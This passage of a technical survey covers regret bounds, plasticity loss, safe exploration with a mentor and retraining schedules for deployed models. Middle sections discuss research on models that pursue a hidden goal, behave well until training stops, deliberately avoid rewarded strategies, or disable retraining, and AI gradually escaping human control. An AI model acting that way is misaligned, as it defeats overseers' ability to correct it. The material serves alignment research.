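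Later experiments cast more doubt on the premise. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of image types, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, but the networks got worse at learning them. According to an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. This decline in the ability to learn new tasks is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old tasks.

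These results do not contradict an ordinary regret bound, because a network that relearns every task as well as a fresh one would be a moving comparator. Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the premise. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on ground with constant friction using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Regret against its peak policy, which is a fixed comparator, grows in proportion to time, so the developer would have done better to freeze the policy at its peak.

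A simple penalty on large weights allowed the image networks to keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, did best on this problem. It resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values at each step. Convex problems don't need such repairs. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) lists plasticity loss among the challenges that distinguish deep continual learning from the convex case.

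Whether this matters for large language models is less clear. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the word embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens each time. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on other languages generally helped the larger models. Eventually every model got slower at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones held out longer. For a model with $P$ parameters, the decline began after about

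$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. For 100 billion parameters it would be around 80 trillion, but that is more than 300 times the size of the largest model they tested. They describe the effect as relatively small. It also appeared in three of the smaller models when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes are not its only cause.

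Abrupt changes seem to make loss of plasticity worse. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) repeatedly gave images of digits new random labels. A plain network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect for most of the run. Their explanation is that a good solution moves only slightly with each step, so gradient descent can follow it. Much of the drift in deployment is probably gradual too. Liu and Mou give the example of the word "sick", which acquired its approving sense while the old one remained in use.

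One result from a large model is more encouraging. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on a series of tasks, and found that it kept learning new ones well. The training changed only about 100 million added parameters, which the paper argues was plenty because rewards carry far less information per episode than worked examples do.

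Developers can avoid plasticity loss by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice. This also protects against forgetting, a risk that *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) associates with every round of updates to a deployed model. But it is expensive and slow, and if it quadruples the latency, the worst-case bound doubles.

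Overall, the evidence counts against relying on plain SGD to keep learning indefinitely. It is compatible with Christiano's premise if the developer takes precautions and sometimes starts again from scratch, although nobody has proved a regret bound for that procedure either.

### A training signal for new inputs

Even a network that never loses plasticity learns only what its training signal rewards. Continual retraining means the model doesn't have to generalise far beyond its data, but the signal must then be accurate on each new kind of input as it appears. Suppose human raters judge a model's code reliably until the model starts writing a new kind of program, in which they tend to overlook a serious flaw. They approve the flawed programs, and each retraining makes the model more likely to produce them.

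This adds a term to the bound that does not shrink with time. If the signal misjudges utility by at most $\beta$ on average, for both the model's decisions and the comparator's, true regret can exceed measured regret by up to $2\beta T$. With $\beta = 0.05\rho$ and a million decisions, this is $100{,}000\rho$, as much as the delay adds. After 100 million decisions with the same latency, the delay adds only $0.01\rho$ per decision, but the faulty signal may still add $0.1\rho$.

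In the post, Christiano treats generalisation from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't as a core difficulty, and counts it as part of finding a good objective. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. The realistic aim is to do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what one knows at the time. Retraining therefore leaves a hard problem unsolved, but the objection does not refute the post.

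Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. In training, one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and simulated human judges settle the points that remain. The developer continues this training during deployment, where every answer and action is open to debate, and retrains every $k$ steps. Random mistakes by the judges should average out, but systematic ones would not. Buhl and colleagues therefore exclude questions that involve value judgements and keep to topics on which people are likely to have less systematic bias.

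Exploration is another gap. This is a bandit problem, so Christiano assumes the model sometimes acts at random. Buhl and colleagues worry that a capable model could avoid certain highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them. Their argument depends on a guarantee that this isn't happening, and they say they don't yet know how to get one.

A commenter on Christiano's post has since said that low-stakes alignment is mostly solved because existing techniques work well enough. That may be true for tasks whose results people can check, but it is much less clear for work that the people judging it can't assess.

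### How low the stakes really are

It is easy to underestimate $\rho$. Suppose ten approvals are enough to switch off a safety system, and a model can give them one at a time. Each of the first nine does no harm if an aligned model takes over afterwards, but the tenth switches the system off. Since $U_t$ depends on the state of the world at step $t$, $\rho$ has to cover all the harm from the tenth approval, even though each approval looks minor. Small decisions are therefore low-stakes only if they can't lead to a state where one more would do serious harm.

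Copies of a model also share their weights, so the same flaw can affect thousands of decisions before the next retraining. Christiano therefore considers the target meaningful only if $\rho k$, the damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The sharper bound relaxes this condition, but it is still demanding. In the earlier example, keeping the regret below 1% of the total value at stake would require $\rho$ to be at most a ten-millionth of that value. A single trap, from which there is no recovery, can easily destroy more value than that.

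Buhl and colleagues try to make the stakes low by design. Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions the agent can combine. Their sketch assumes that each remaining error has the worst consequences possible in that setting. This design is a plausible way to meet the low-stakes condition for a narrow use, but many commercial agents act directly on users' accounts and live systems.

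A low-stakes world could still go badly wrong. Christiano imagines one with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, the situation can deteriorate without any single shock. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he described a similar world that gradually drifts "off the rails" as people understand less and less of what AI systems are doing. By the time they notice, the systems may be able to stop them from taking the work back, so bad feedback at low stakes can lead to high stakes later.

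### Models that behave well until training stops

Some alignment researchers worry that training could produce a model that has its own goal and behaves well only to avoid being changed. Such a model might start to pursue its goal once the developer freezes its weights. If training never stops, the model can always be changed, so the problem might seem to require separate training and deployment phases.

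One argument is that continual training deters misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves risks having its goal altered at the next update, which would come sooner than a human decision to shut it down. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that continual training may make misbehaviour harder, but he thinks it doesn't make the wrong goal any less likely to arise. He also argues that delay isn't necessarily good, because a model that waits will still act at some point, even if it has to gamble, while one that misbehaves early, in ways people can recover from, at least gives a warning.

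A different argument is that learned goals cause trouble only because developers fix the parameters before the model meets its real inputs. Hubinger replies with a simple learner that takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and immediately updates its weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + r_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t).$$

This setup is standard reinforcement learning without a deployment phase. The updates are the same, so if standard reinforcement learning can produce a model that pursues its own goal, this setup can too. The lack of a deployment phase makes a difference only if the model has learned that there won't be one, and even then the model may predict a better opportunity to pursue its goal in the future.

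The other side proposed optimising all the parameters completely before every action. Any remaining misbehaviour would then be a fault in the objective. Hubinger accepts that whether the best possible policy is aligned depends on the objective, but doubts that complete optimisation at each step makes sense, since convergence is a property of a long process. The proposal would also require far too much computation. Actual retraining makes limited changes at intervals, which is much closer to Hubinger's example.

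The dispute matters less when every decision is low-stakes. If the signal detects the bad decisions and the network still learns from them, a regret bound limits the total loss from them whatever the model's goal is. But a model that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave is waiting for a high-stakes decision. Hubinger points out that the change from situations where misbehaviour can't benefit the model to one where it can is itself a distribution shift, and a very hard one to avoid. The first such opportunity comes before there is any data on how the model handles it, and the model could use it to disable the retraining that would have corrected it.

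## Learning in deployment when some mistakes cannot be undone

In a low-stakes setting, a developer can tolerate some bad decisions until the model is retrained. Online learners generally achieve their regret bounds similarly, by trying actions and observing the results. Such trial and error is unacceptable for a surgical robot, or for an agent that can delete a hospital's records, because a single trial may do irreparable damage.

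### Heaven and hell

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to heaven, where the agent receives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to hell, where it receives 0. It can never leave either place. In world 1 the left button leads to heaven and in world 2 the right button does, and the agent can't find out which world it is in without pressing a button.

If the agent presses the left button with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)(T-1)$ in world 1 and $p(T-1)$ in world 2. These sum to $T-1$, so at least one is $(T-1)/2$ or more, which is about 5,000 for 10,000 rounds. No algorithm can have a lower expected regret than this in both worlds, because the agent makes the only decision that matters before it gets any feedback.

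The frozen model that had to choose between two experts had a similar problem, which Hedge avoided by continuing to update. Updating doesn't help here, because the agent learns which button it should have pressed only after the first round, when it can no longer use that information.

Hell is a trap, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time once the agent reaches it. Averaging regret over a prior doesn't remove the problem. If world 2 has a probability of 1%, even the best policy has a Bayesian regret of about 0.01 per round, however long the agent runs. So Kosoy's wider claim that reasonable reinforcement learning algorithms have vanishing Bayesian regret can't hold for a prior that includes both worlds.

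### How ordinary bounds avoid the problem

This is consistent with the bound for Hedge, which compares the learner with alternatives facing the same sequence of inputs. Once the agent is in hell, every action earns 0, so no alternative does better from there and regret stops growing. Regret therefore doesn't include the reward the agent could have earned in heaven.

Theorems about reinforcement learning usually deal with traps in one of three ways. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting point after each one, as the racing game did when it put a fallen kart back on the track. A third group measures each episode's regret from wherever earlier episodes left the agent, so an agent stuck in a trap can still have sublinear regret.

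Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this last sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Suppose an agent takes a random action in 1% of rounds, and one of its two actions is fatal. Exploration then has a 0.5% chance of killing the agent in each round, so its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is below 1%.

Simulators make such exploration harmless, but only if they reproduce the real-world features that make an action fatal. A fleet of identical machines also resembles a series of episodes, since the developer can use what it learns from one vehicle's crash to improve the others, but it has to accept those crashes in order to learn from them.

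Another approach is to freeze the model before deployment. A frozen model doesn't take actions in order to learn from them, so it avoids the accidents that deliberate exploration would cause. But it never discovers what it got wrong. If its usual action earns 0.6 per round and an action it never tries would earn 0.9, it loses 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, and the loss keeps growing. Freezing also doesn't protect the model from traps it has misjudged. If it wrongly treats a fatal action as safe, it will take that action when the occasion arises.

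To do better, the agent needs some knowledge of the traps before it reaches them. A developer could list the forbidden actions, but much of what people know about danger is complicated, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. Kosoy therefore prefers to keep a human in the loop.

### Delegating to an advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent works in an environment that is never reset, and it can either choose an action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the world just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and its result.

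Kosoy's advisor doesn't have to be very good. It must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier version of the theory required the advisor to choose the optimal action more often than any other. Under the weaker conditions, always delegating may give poor results. For example, if all ten actions in a bandit problem are safe, someone who picks among them at random qualifies as an advisor for $\epsilon = 0.05$. The agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and from the rewards which are good.

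The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and plan to follow its best policy for a while.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that is still in play. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action, delegate.
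3. Update the beliefs on what happened, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

In the two-button example, the agent might draw world 1 and plan to press left. A safe advisor would never press left in world 2, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses left, which rules out world 2. This single delegation reduces the regret from about 5,000 to zero.

Delegations are rare in the long run because the agent learns from each one. It delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so seeing what the advisor does reduces its uncertainty by at least a certain amount, and that uncertainty starts at only $\ln N$. Kosoy proves that total regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the agent's effective planning horizon. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000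 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

The constants are large, however. The regret bound contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing for horizons shorter than about a trillion steps. Lowering the threshold $\eta$ reduces the risk that the agent discards the true hypothesis, which may lead it into a trap, but increases the number of delegations the proof allows. With 16 hypotheses and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a threshold of 0.001 keeps that risk to at most 1.5% but allows roughly 73,000 delegations.

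The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2019), says the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions", although Kosoy thinks they already capture some of the most essential features of the problem. The result still shows that a regret bound is possible with traps and without resets.

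### Keeping the total risk small

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of hypotheses and change what the agent tries to maximise. In each round the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right one. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all $T$ rounds is then the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

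$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

To see why the product matters, suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds. The agent's average regret per round, measured in the ordinary way, is only 0.0001, but its probability of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds is 37%.

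Sublinear regret is therefore not enough, and Plaut and colleagues require the expected total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. The total can shrink even though risk accumulates with each round, because the agent knows $T$ in advance and can be more cautious when the run is longer.

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor. To apply an answer to new inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

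$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If the mentor took some action for input $x'$, then taking the same action for a similar input $x$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would have done for $x$. With $L = 1$ and inputs 0.001 apart, the added risk is at most 0.1 percentage points.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks its mentor questions only rarely in the long run has a worst-case regret that tends to 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the algorithm learns nothing about the other sections when it asks about one.

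For example, with 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Local generalisation keeps the average risk of irreversible harm from a wrong action at or below 0.0025%, but the agent takes around 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding irreversible harm is below 1 in 10,000.

The problem is solvable when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and one of two other conditions holds.

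- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner while some policy in the class still fits every answer. The inputs can then be arbitrary.
- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no region of the input space is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution.

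Threshold rules can meet only the second condition, because the adversary can keep halving the interval of possible cutoffs. Smooth inputs prevent this. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a uniform baseline, the next input falls in a given interval of width 0.0001 with probability at most 0.1%, so the adversary can't keep aiming at it. Either condition is also enough for ordinary online learning, where no mistake can be catastrophic.

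The algorithm combines Hedge with a rule for asking:

1. Hedge, running over a finite set of policies that approximates the mentor's class, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier input on which the mentor demonstrated that same action.
3. If even that one is further away than a threshold $r$, the agent asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
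4. In a small random fraction of rounds the agent asks anyway, and uses the answer to update Hedge's weights.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the rule for asking limits the harm each one can do. If the agent makes $K$ mistakes, they add at most $LrK$ to the probability of catastrophe. With $L = 1$, a threshold of $r = 0.0001$ and 50 mistakes, they add at most 0.5 percentage points.

With a suitable threshold, regret and the fraction of rounds with a question both go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. If $n$ numbers describe each input, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the fraction is of order $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For $n = 1$ and a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 0.10.

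### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could still be of little use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an agent that must also earn reward in a world where its actions determine which states it reaches, possibly permanently. The agent's regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same starting point, minus the agent's own total. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is $T-1$, which correctly reflects the reward the agent lost by ending up in the wrong state.

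Their proof starts with any algorithm that learns well when it sees the correct action in every round. They show that it still learns well when it sees the correct action only in a random sample of rounds. They then add the rule about asking in unfamiliar states, which turns it into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.

The last step needs no change to the algorithm. A mistake may send the agent to a worse state, which can reduce its reward by at most 1 in each remaining round. If $\delta$ bounds the agent's total added risk, its regret in reward is at most $(T+1)\delta$. For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.02$, that is about 200, or 0.02 per round.

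This works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The bound on added risk therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the proof can use payoffs that track the agent's chances of reaching good states. DAgger's guarantee became useless when one mistake could ruin the whole run, but this guarantee allows such mistakes provided the total probability of ruin goes to zero.

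The resulting regret per round and fraction of rounds with a question both shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. But the rate becomes much slower as $n$ grows.

| Numbers describing a state ($n$) | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ after a million rounds | Increase in $T$ needed to halve it |
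|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.10 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.53 | About 4 million times |
| 100 | 0.93 | About $6\times10^{60}$ times |

Language models represent text with vectors of thousands of numbers, though the effective dimension may be much lower. Plaut and colleagues expect an initial set of data to help a great deal, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. They have not proved a bound for that case and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

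Kosoy's result is stronger in one respect. Kosoy's agent observes rewards, so it can end up doing much better than its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will come close to its mentor's performance.

### Whether deployed agents meet the assumptions

The mentor has to be available for as long as the agent runs, because questions become rarer but their total keeps growing. With $n = 2$, the rates in the table correspond to about 100,000 questions in the first million rounds and 3.2 million in the first 64 million. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, whereas a retraining loop can use feedback that arrives weeks later. That is workable for a coding agent that can wait overnight, but not for a self-driving car on a motorway. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might also learn caution from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, as people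 do after food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this.

The mentor must be safe as well. An agent that is nearly as safe as its mentor is still not safe enough if the mentor has a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per round. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

That condition is harder to meet than it may seem, because the mentor has to be safe in the states where the agent asks for help. An administrator who has run a database for years without accidents may still make a serious mistake when taking over halfway through a migration that an AI agent designed. Language models used as teachers have a similar difficulty when they continue a long passage written by a student model. The theory of Plaut and colleagues also treats the mentor as a fixed function of the input, but real supervisors get tired, change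 shifts and disagree with each other.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs is probably the hardest requirement. Two shell commands can differ by one character, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes everything. Local generalisation can still hold if some representation places these commands far apart, but the agent must then be able to measure distances in that representation. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

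CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) offers some evidence on imperfect detectors. It studies agents that may pursue the wrong goal in new situations and can ask for help when they are uncertain. Asking mostly helped, but the methods had "substantial weaknesses". Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign that an input is unfamiliar, since a network can be confidently wrong about an input unlike anything it has seen.

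Finally, the agent has to keep learning from the answers. Suppose a developer replaces Hedge with a frozen model that disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds. Over a million rounds, it would make 10,000 mistakes if it never asked for help. With $L = 1$, keeping the added risk below 1% would require a threshold of one millionth. Covering even the interval from 0 to 1 that finely can take about a million questions, or about one for every round. A frozen model can ask for help, but the theorem no longer shows that it can be both safe and increasingly independent. If it also loses the mentor's answers at the end of each session, it will have to ask the same questions in the next one.

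## How often a deployed model has to be updated

Most of the guarantees that still hold when the world changes assume that the learner updates after every round, but developers replace their models only from time to time. The series of releases then acts as a single learner that updates rarely and stays frozen between releases.

Suppose this learner makes $T$ decisions using $M$ versions. It is an ordinary frozen model if $M=1$ and an ordinary online learner if $M=T$. How much regret a small $M$ adds depends mostly on whether the world stays the same. If it does, four or five versions can be nearly as good as a million, but if the world can change in any way at any time, the developer may need hundreds of thousands.

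### A few large batches

Clinical trials have the same problem. Doctors treat patients in groups, because it can take months to find out whether a treatment worked. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) analyses this as a bandit problem with two treatments. The average result of each treatment is fixed, and the two averages differ by an unknown amount $\Delta$ between 0 and 1. The policy must choose treatments for a whole batch of patients before seeing any of that batch's results.

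Their policy extends explore-then-commit to several batches.

1. Give both treatments equally often in the first batch.
2. After each batch, compare the average results. If the difference is too large to be chance, use the better treatment from then on.
3. Otherwise, split the next batch equally as well.
4. Before the last batch, choose the treatment with the better average, however small the difference. Further exploration would be pointless, because no later decision could benefit from it.

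The batches should grow. It takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ patients to tell the treatments apart, so if the policy still can't do so after $t$ patients, $\Delta$ is probably no more than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. The worse treatment is then only slightly worse, and the policy can afford a much larger batch. If batch $k$ ends with patient $t_k$, the next batch adds at most about $t_{k+1}/\sqrt{t_k}$ to the regret. The worst case is lowest when every batch can add about the same amount $a$, which leads to the schedule

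$$t_1 = a, \qquad t_{k+1} = a\sqrt{t_k}, \qquad a \approx T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}.$$

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives this simplified form. For a million patients and four batches, $a$ is about 1,585, and the results are reviewed after about 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 patients. With four equal batches, the first would contain 250,000 patients. Half of them would get the worse treatment, for a regret of 125,000 if $\Delta$ is 1.

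The worst-case regret is of order $a$, which falls very quickly as the number of batches rises. The figures below are for a million patients and ignore constants and logarithms.

| Number of batches | Order of worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Two batches give the $T^{2/3}$ rate of ordinary explore-then-commit. Getting within a constant factor of the optimal $\sqrt{T}$ takes about $\log_2 \ln T$ batches, or about four for a million patients and five for a trillion.

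The constants in the proof are large, but the policy did well in simulations. With normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, it had lower regret with five batches than UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm, had with roughly 50. UCB2 did better in most other cases. However, Perchet and colleagues calculate that in a study that measures results after six months, UCB2 could need 56 batches and take 28 years, while their schedule would take a year and a half.

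Gao and colleagues extend the result to any number of options and prove that no policy can reach the optimal rate with substantially fewer than $\log\log T$ batches. Letting the policy choose the size of each batch as it goes along doesn't help much. If the best option is better than the others by a clear margin, a fully sequential learner's regret can grow only with $\log T$, and a batched policy needs roughly $\log T$ batches to match that.

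Real decisions also depend on the input. In a linear contextual bandit, each option comes with a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) show that about $\log\log T$ updates are enough in this setting too, if the lists of features are i.i.d. across rounds. Between updates, their algorithm keeps its estimated weights fixed but records which features it has tried, and uses this record to decide what to explore next. Its parameters are frozen while its state changes, much like a language model within a conversation. Yu and Oh argue that retraining is often the bottleneck in deployed systems, because it can require combining logs, privacy checks and human validation.

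### Retraining each time the data doubles

A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand is given the actual demand a day later, whatever it predicted, so it doesn't need to explore. *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (Sima, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a learner gets this kind of feedback and the data are i.i.d., it can update very rarely and still have at most twice the total loss of one that retrains after every round.

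Let $\bar L(t)$ be the expected loss on a new example of a model trained on $t$ examples. The theorem assumes that this learning curve never rises as $t$ grows. A learner that retrains after every round has an expected total loss of $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bar L(t)$ over $T$ rounds. The rare learner retrains only when the number of examples reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The version trained on $2^j$ examples serves for the next $2^j$ rounds, so it adds $2^j\bar L(2^j)$ to the total. While the other learner's training set was growing from $2^{j-1}$ to $2^j$ examples, it played $2^{j-1}$ rounds. Its models had seen fewer than $2^j$ examples, so their expected loss was at least $\bar L(2^j)$ in each of those rounds. Therefore

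$$2^j\,\bar L(2^j) \le 2\sum_{t=2^{j-1}}^{2^j-1}\bar L(t).$$

Each version of the rare learner thus loses at most twice what the other learner lost over the preceding stretch, and these stretches don't overlap. The first two rounds add at most $2\bar L(0)$. Summing these bounds gives the factor of two. Over a million rounds, the rare learner needs 20 updates, the last of them after 524,288 examples.

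Sima and colleagues assume that some rule in the class labels every example correctly, so the total loss equals the regret. The proof also works without this assumption when applied to the regret, which is the loss in excess of the best rule's, so rare updates still at most double the regret. This matters because a factor of two on the total loss would be a poor guarantee if even the best rule were wrong 10% of the time.

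Learning curves in practice often follow a power law, $\bar L(t)\approx t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. A developer who knows $\alpha$ can manage with about $\log\log T$ updates. With $S$ updates, the schedule is to retrain after

$$\tau_i = T^{(1-\alpha^i)/(1-\alpha^{S+1})}$$

examples, for $i = 1,\dots,S$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, three updates and a million rounds, these times are about 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000, exactly as in the clinical trial with four batches. The schedules agree because the error in an average of $t$ results also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

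The next table compares several schedules for a model that is always wrong before its first update and has an error rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ examples.

| Updates in a million rounds | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| One after every round | 2,000 |
| 20, each time the data doubles | 2,400 |
| 3, on the power-law schedule | 5,400 |
| None | 1,000,000 |

In a service with constant traffic, a doubling schedule that starts on the first day would retrain the model after 1, 2, 4 and 8 days and so on. The ninth update would come after 256 days and the tenth more than eight months later. A large model also starts with a lot of training data. If its use adds 1% more data of the same kind and $\alpha$ is ½, retraining reduces the error by only about 0.5%. Most of the benefit of frequent retraining must therefore come from data that differs from what the model has already seen.

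Sima and colleagues tested the power-law schedule on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a run of 10,000 digits, the schedule retrains a small network after digits 135, 1,584 and 5,411. This network made three to four times as many errors as one that took a training step after every digit. Some of the gap may be due to less training rather than the timing of the updates, because the first network's settings imply only about 60 training steps, compared with 10,000 for the second.

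The exponent $\alpha$ is rarely known in advance. If the curve follows a power law, an algorithm can estimate the exponent from the losses it observes and still needs only about $\log\log T$ updates. This no longer holds for less regular curves. Sima and colleagues construct a curve that stays between two different power laws, and on this curve any schedule needs nearly $\log T$ updates to stay close to the best possible loss.

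They also prove that no rule for timing just two updates works well on every learning problem. There are two problems for which any rule chosen without knowing which one applies does worse than necessary on at least one of them, by a factor that grows as a power of $T$. The difficulty already appears with a single update. Suppose a developer can retrain once in a million rounds. If the error rate falls like $1/t$, retraining after 1,000 rounds gives about 2,000 errors in total. If it falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, it is better to wait about 10,000 rounds, which gives about 20,000 errors. A developer who waits that long in the first case makes about 10,100 errors, five times as many as necessary, and the untrained model's losses don't reveal which case applies. The doubling schedule avoids this problem by using more updates.

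### Data that changes

If the data changes, the old examples may be useless and the learner has to start again. Sima and colleagues consider data whose distribution changes abruptly $K$ times at unknown moments. Their algorithm counts the errors since the last update. When there are more than chance would explain, it infers that the distribution has changed, waits for enough new examples and retrains on those alone. With $m$ updates available for each of the $K+1$ stretches, and $S$ in all, the total loss is of order

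$$(S+K)\Big(\frac{T}{K+1}\Big)^{1/(m+1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for classes of finite VC dimension that contain a perfect rule for each stretch. With nine changes in a million rounds, this is about 6,000 for 10 updates and 490 for 40.

When the distribution changes gradually, updates no longer become rarer over time, because old data keeps going out of date. If the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most $\gamma$ per round, the same algorithm has a total loss of order $T\gamma^{1/3}$ and makes about $T\gamma^{1/3}$ updates, again ignoring logarithms. For $\gamma$ of one in a million, the average loss is about 0.01 per round, and the algorithm updates the model about once every 100 rounds.

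Against an adversary, the block argument for delayed feedback gives a regret of order $T/\sqrt{M}$ with $M$ versions. *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the losses are convex and the adversary can respond to each decision. Twenty versions were nearly enough for a million i.i.d. examples, but over a million decisions against an adversary they leave a regret of about 0.22 per decision. Getting within a factor of two of the usual $\sqrt{T}$ regret would take about 250,000 versions.

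A simple construction in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) shows where this rate comes from. The learner fixes the batch sizes in advance and, as in the lower bound for delayed feedback, the adversary keeps the rewards fixed within each batch. A coin toss decides which of two options gives a reward of 1 throughout the batch, while the other gives 0, so the learner gets half the available reward on average. By chance, one option typically wins about $\sqrt{M}$ more tosses than the other. Each toss sets the rewards for $T/M$ rounds, so the better option finishes ahead by about $T/\sqrt{M}$.

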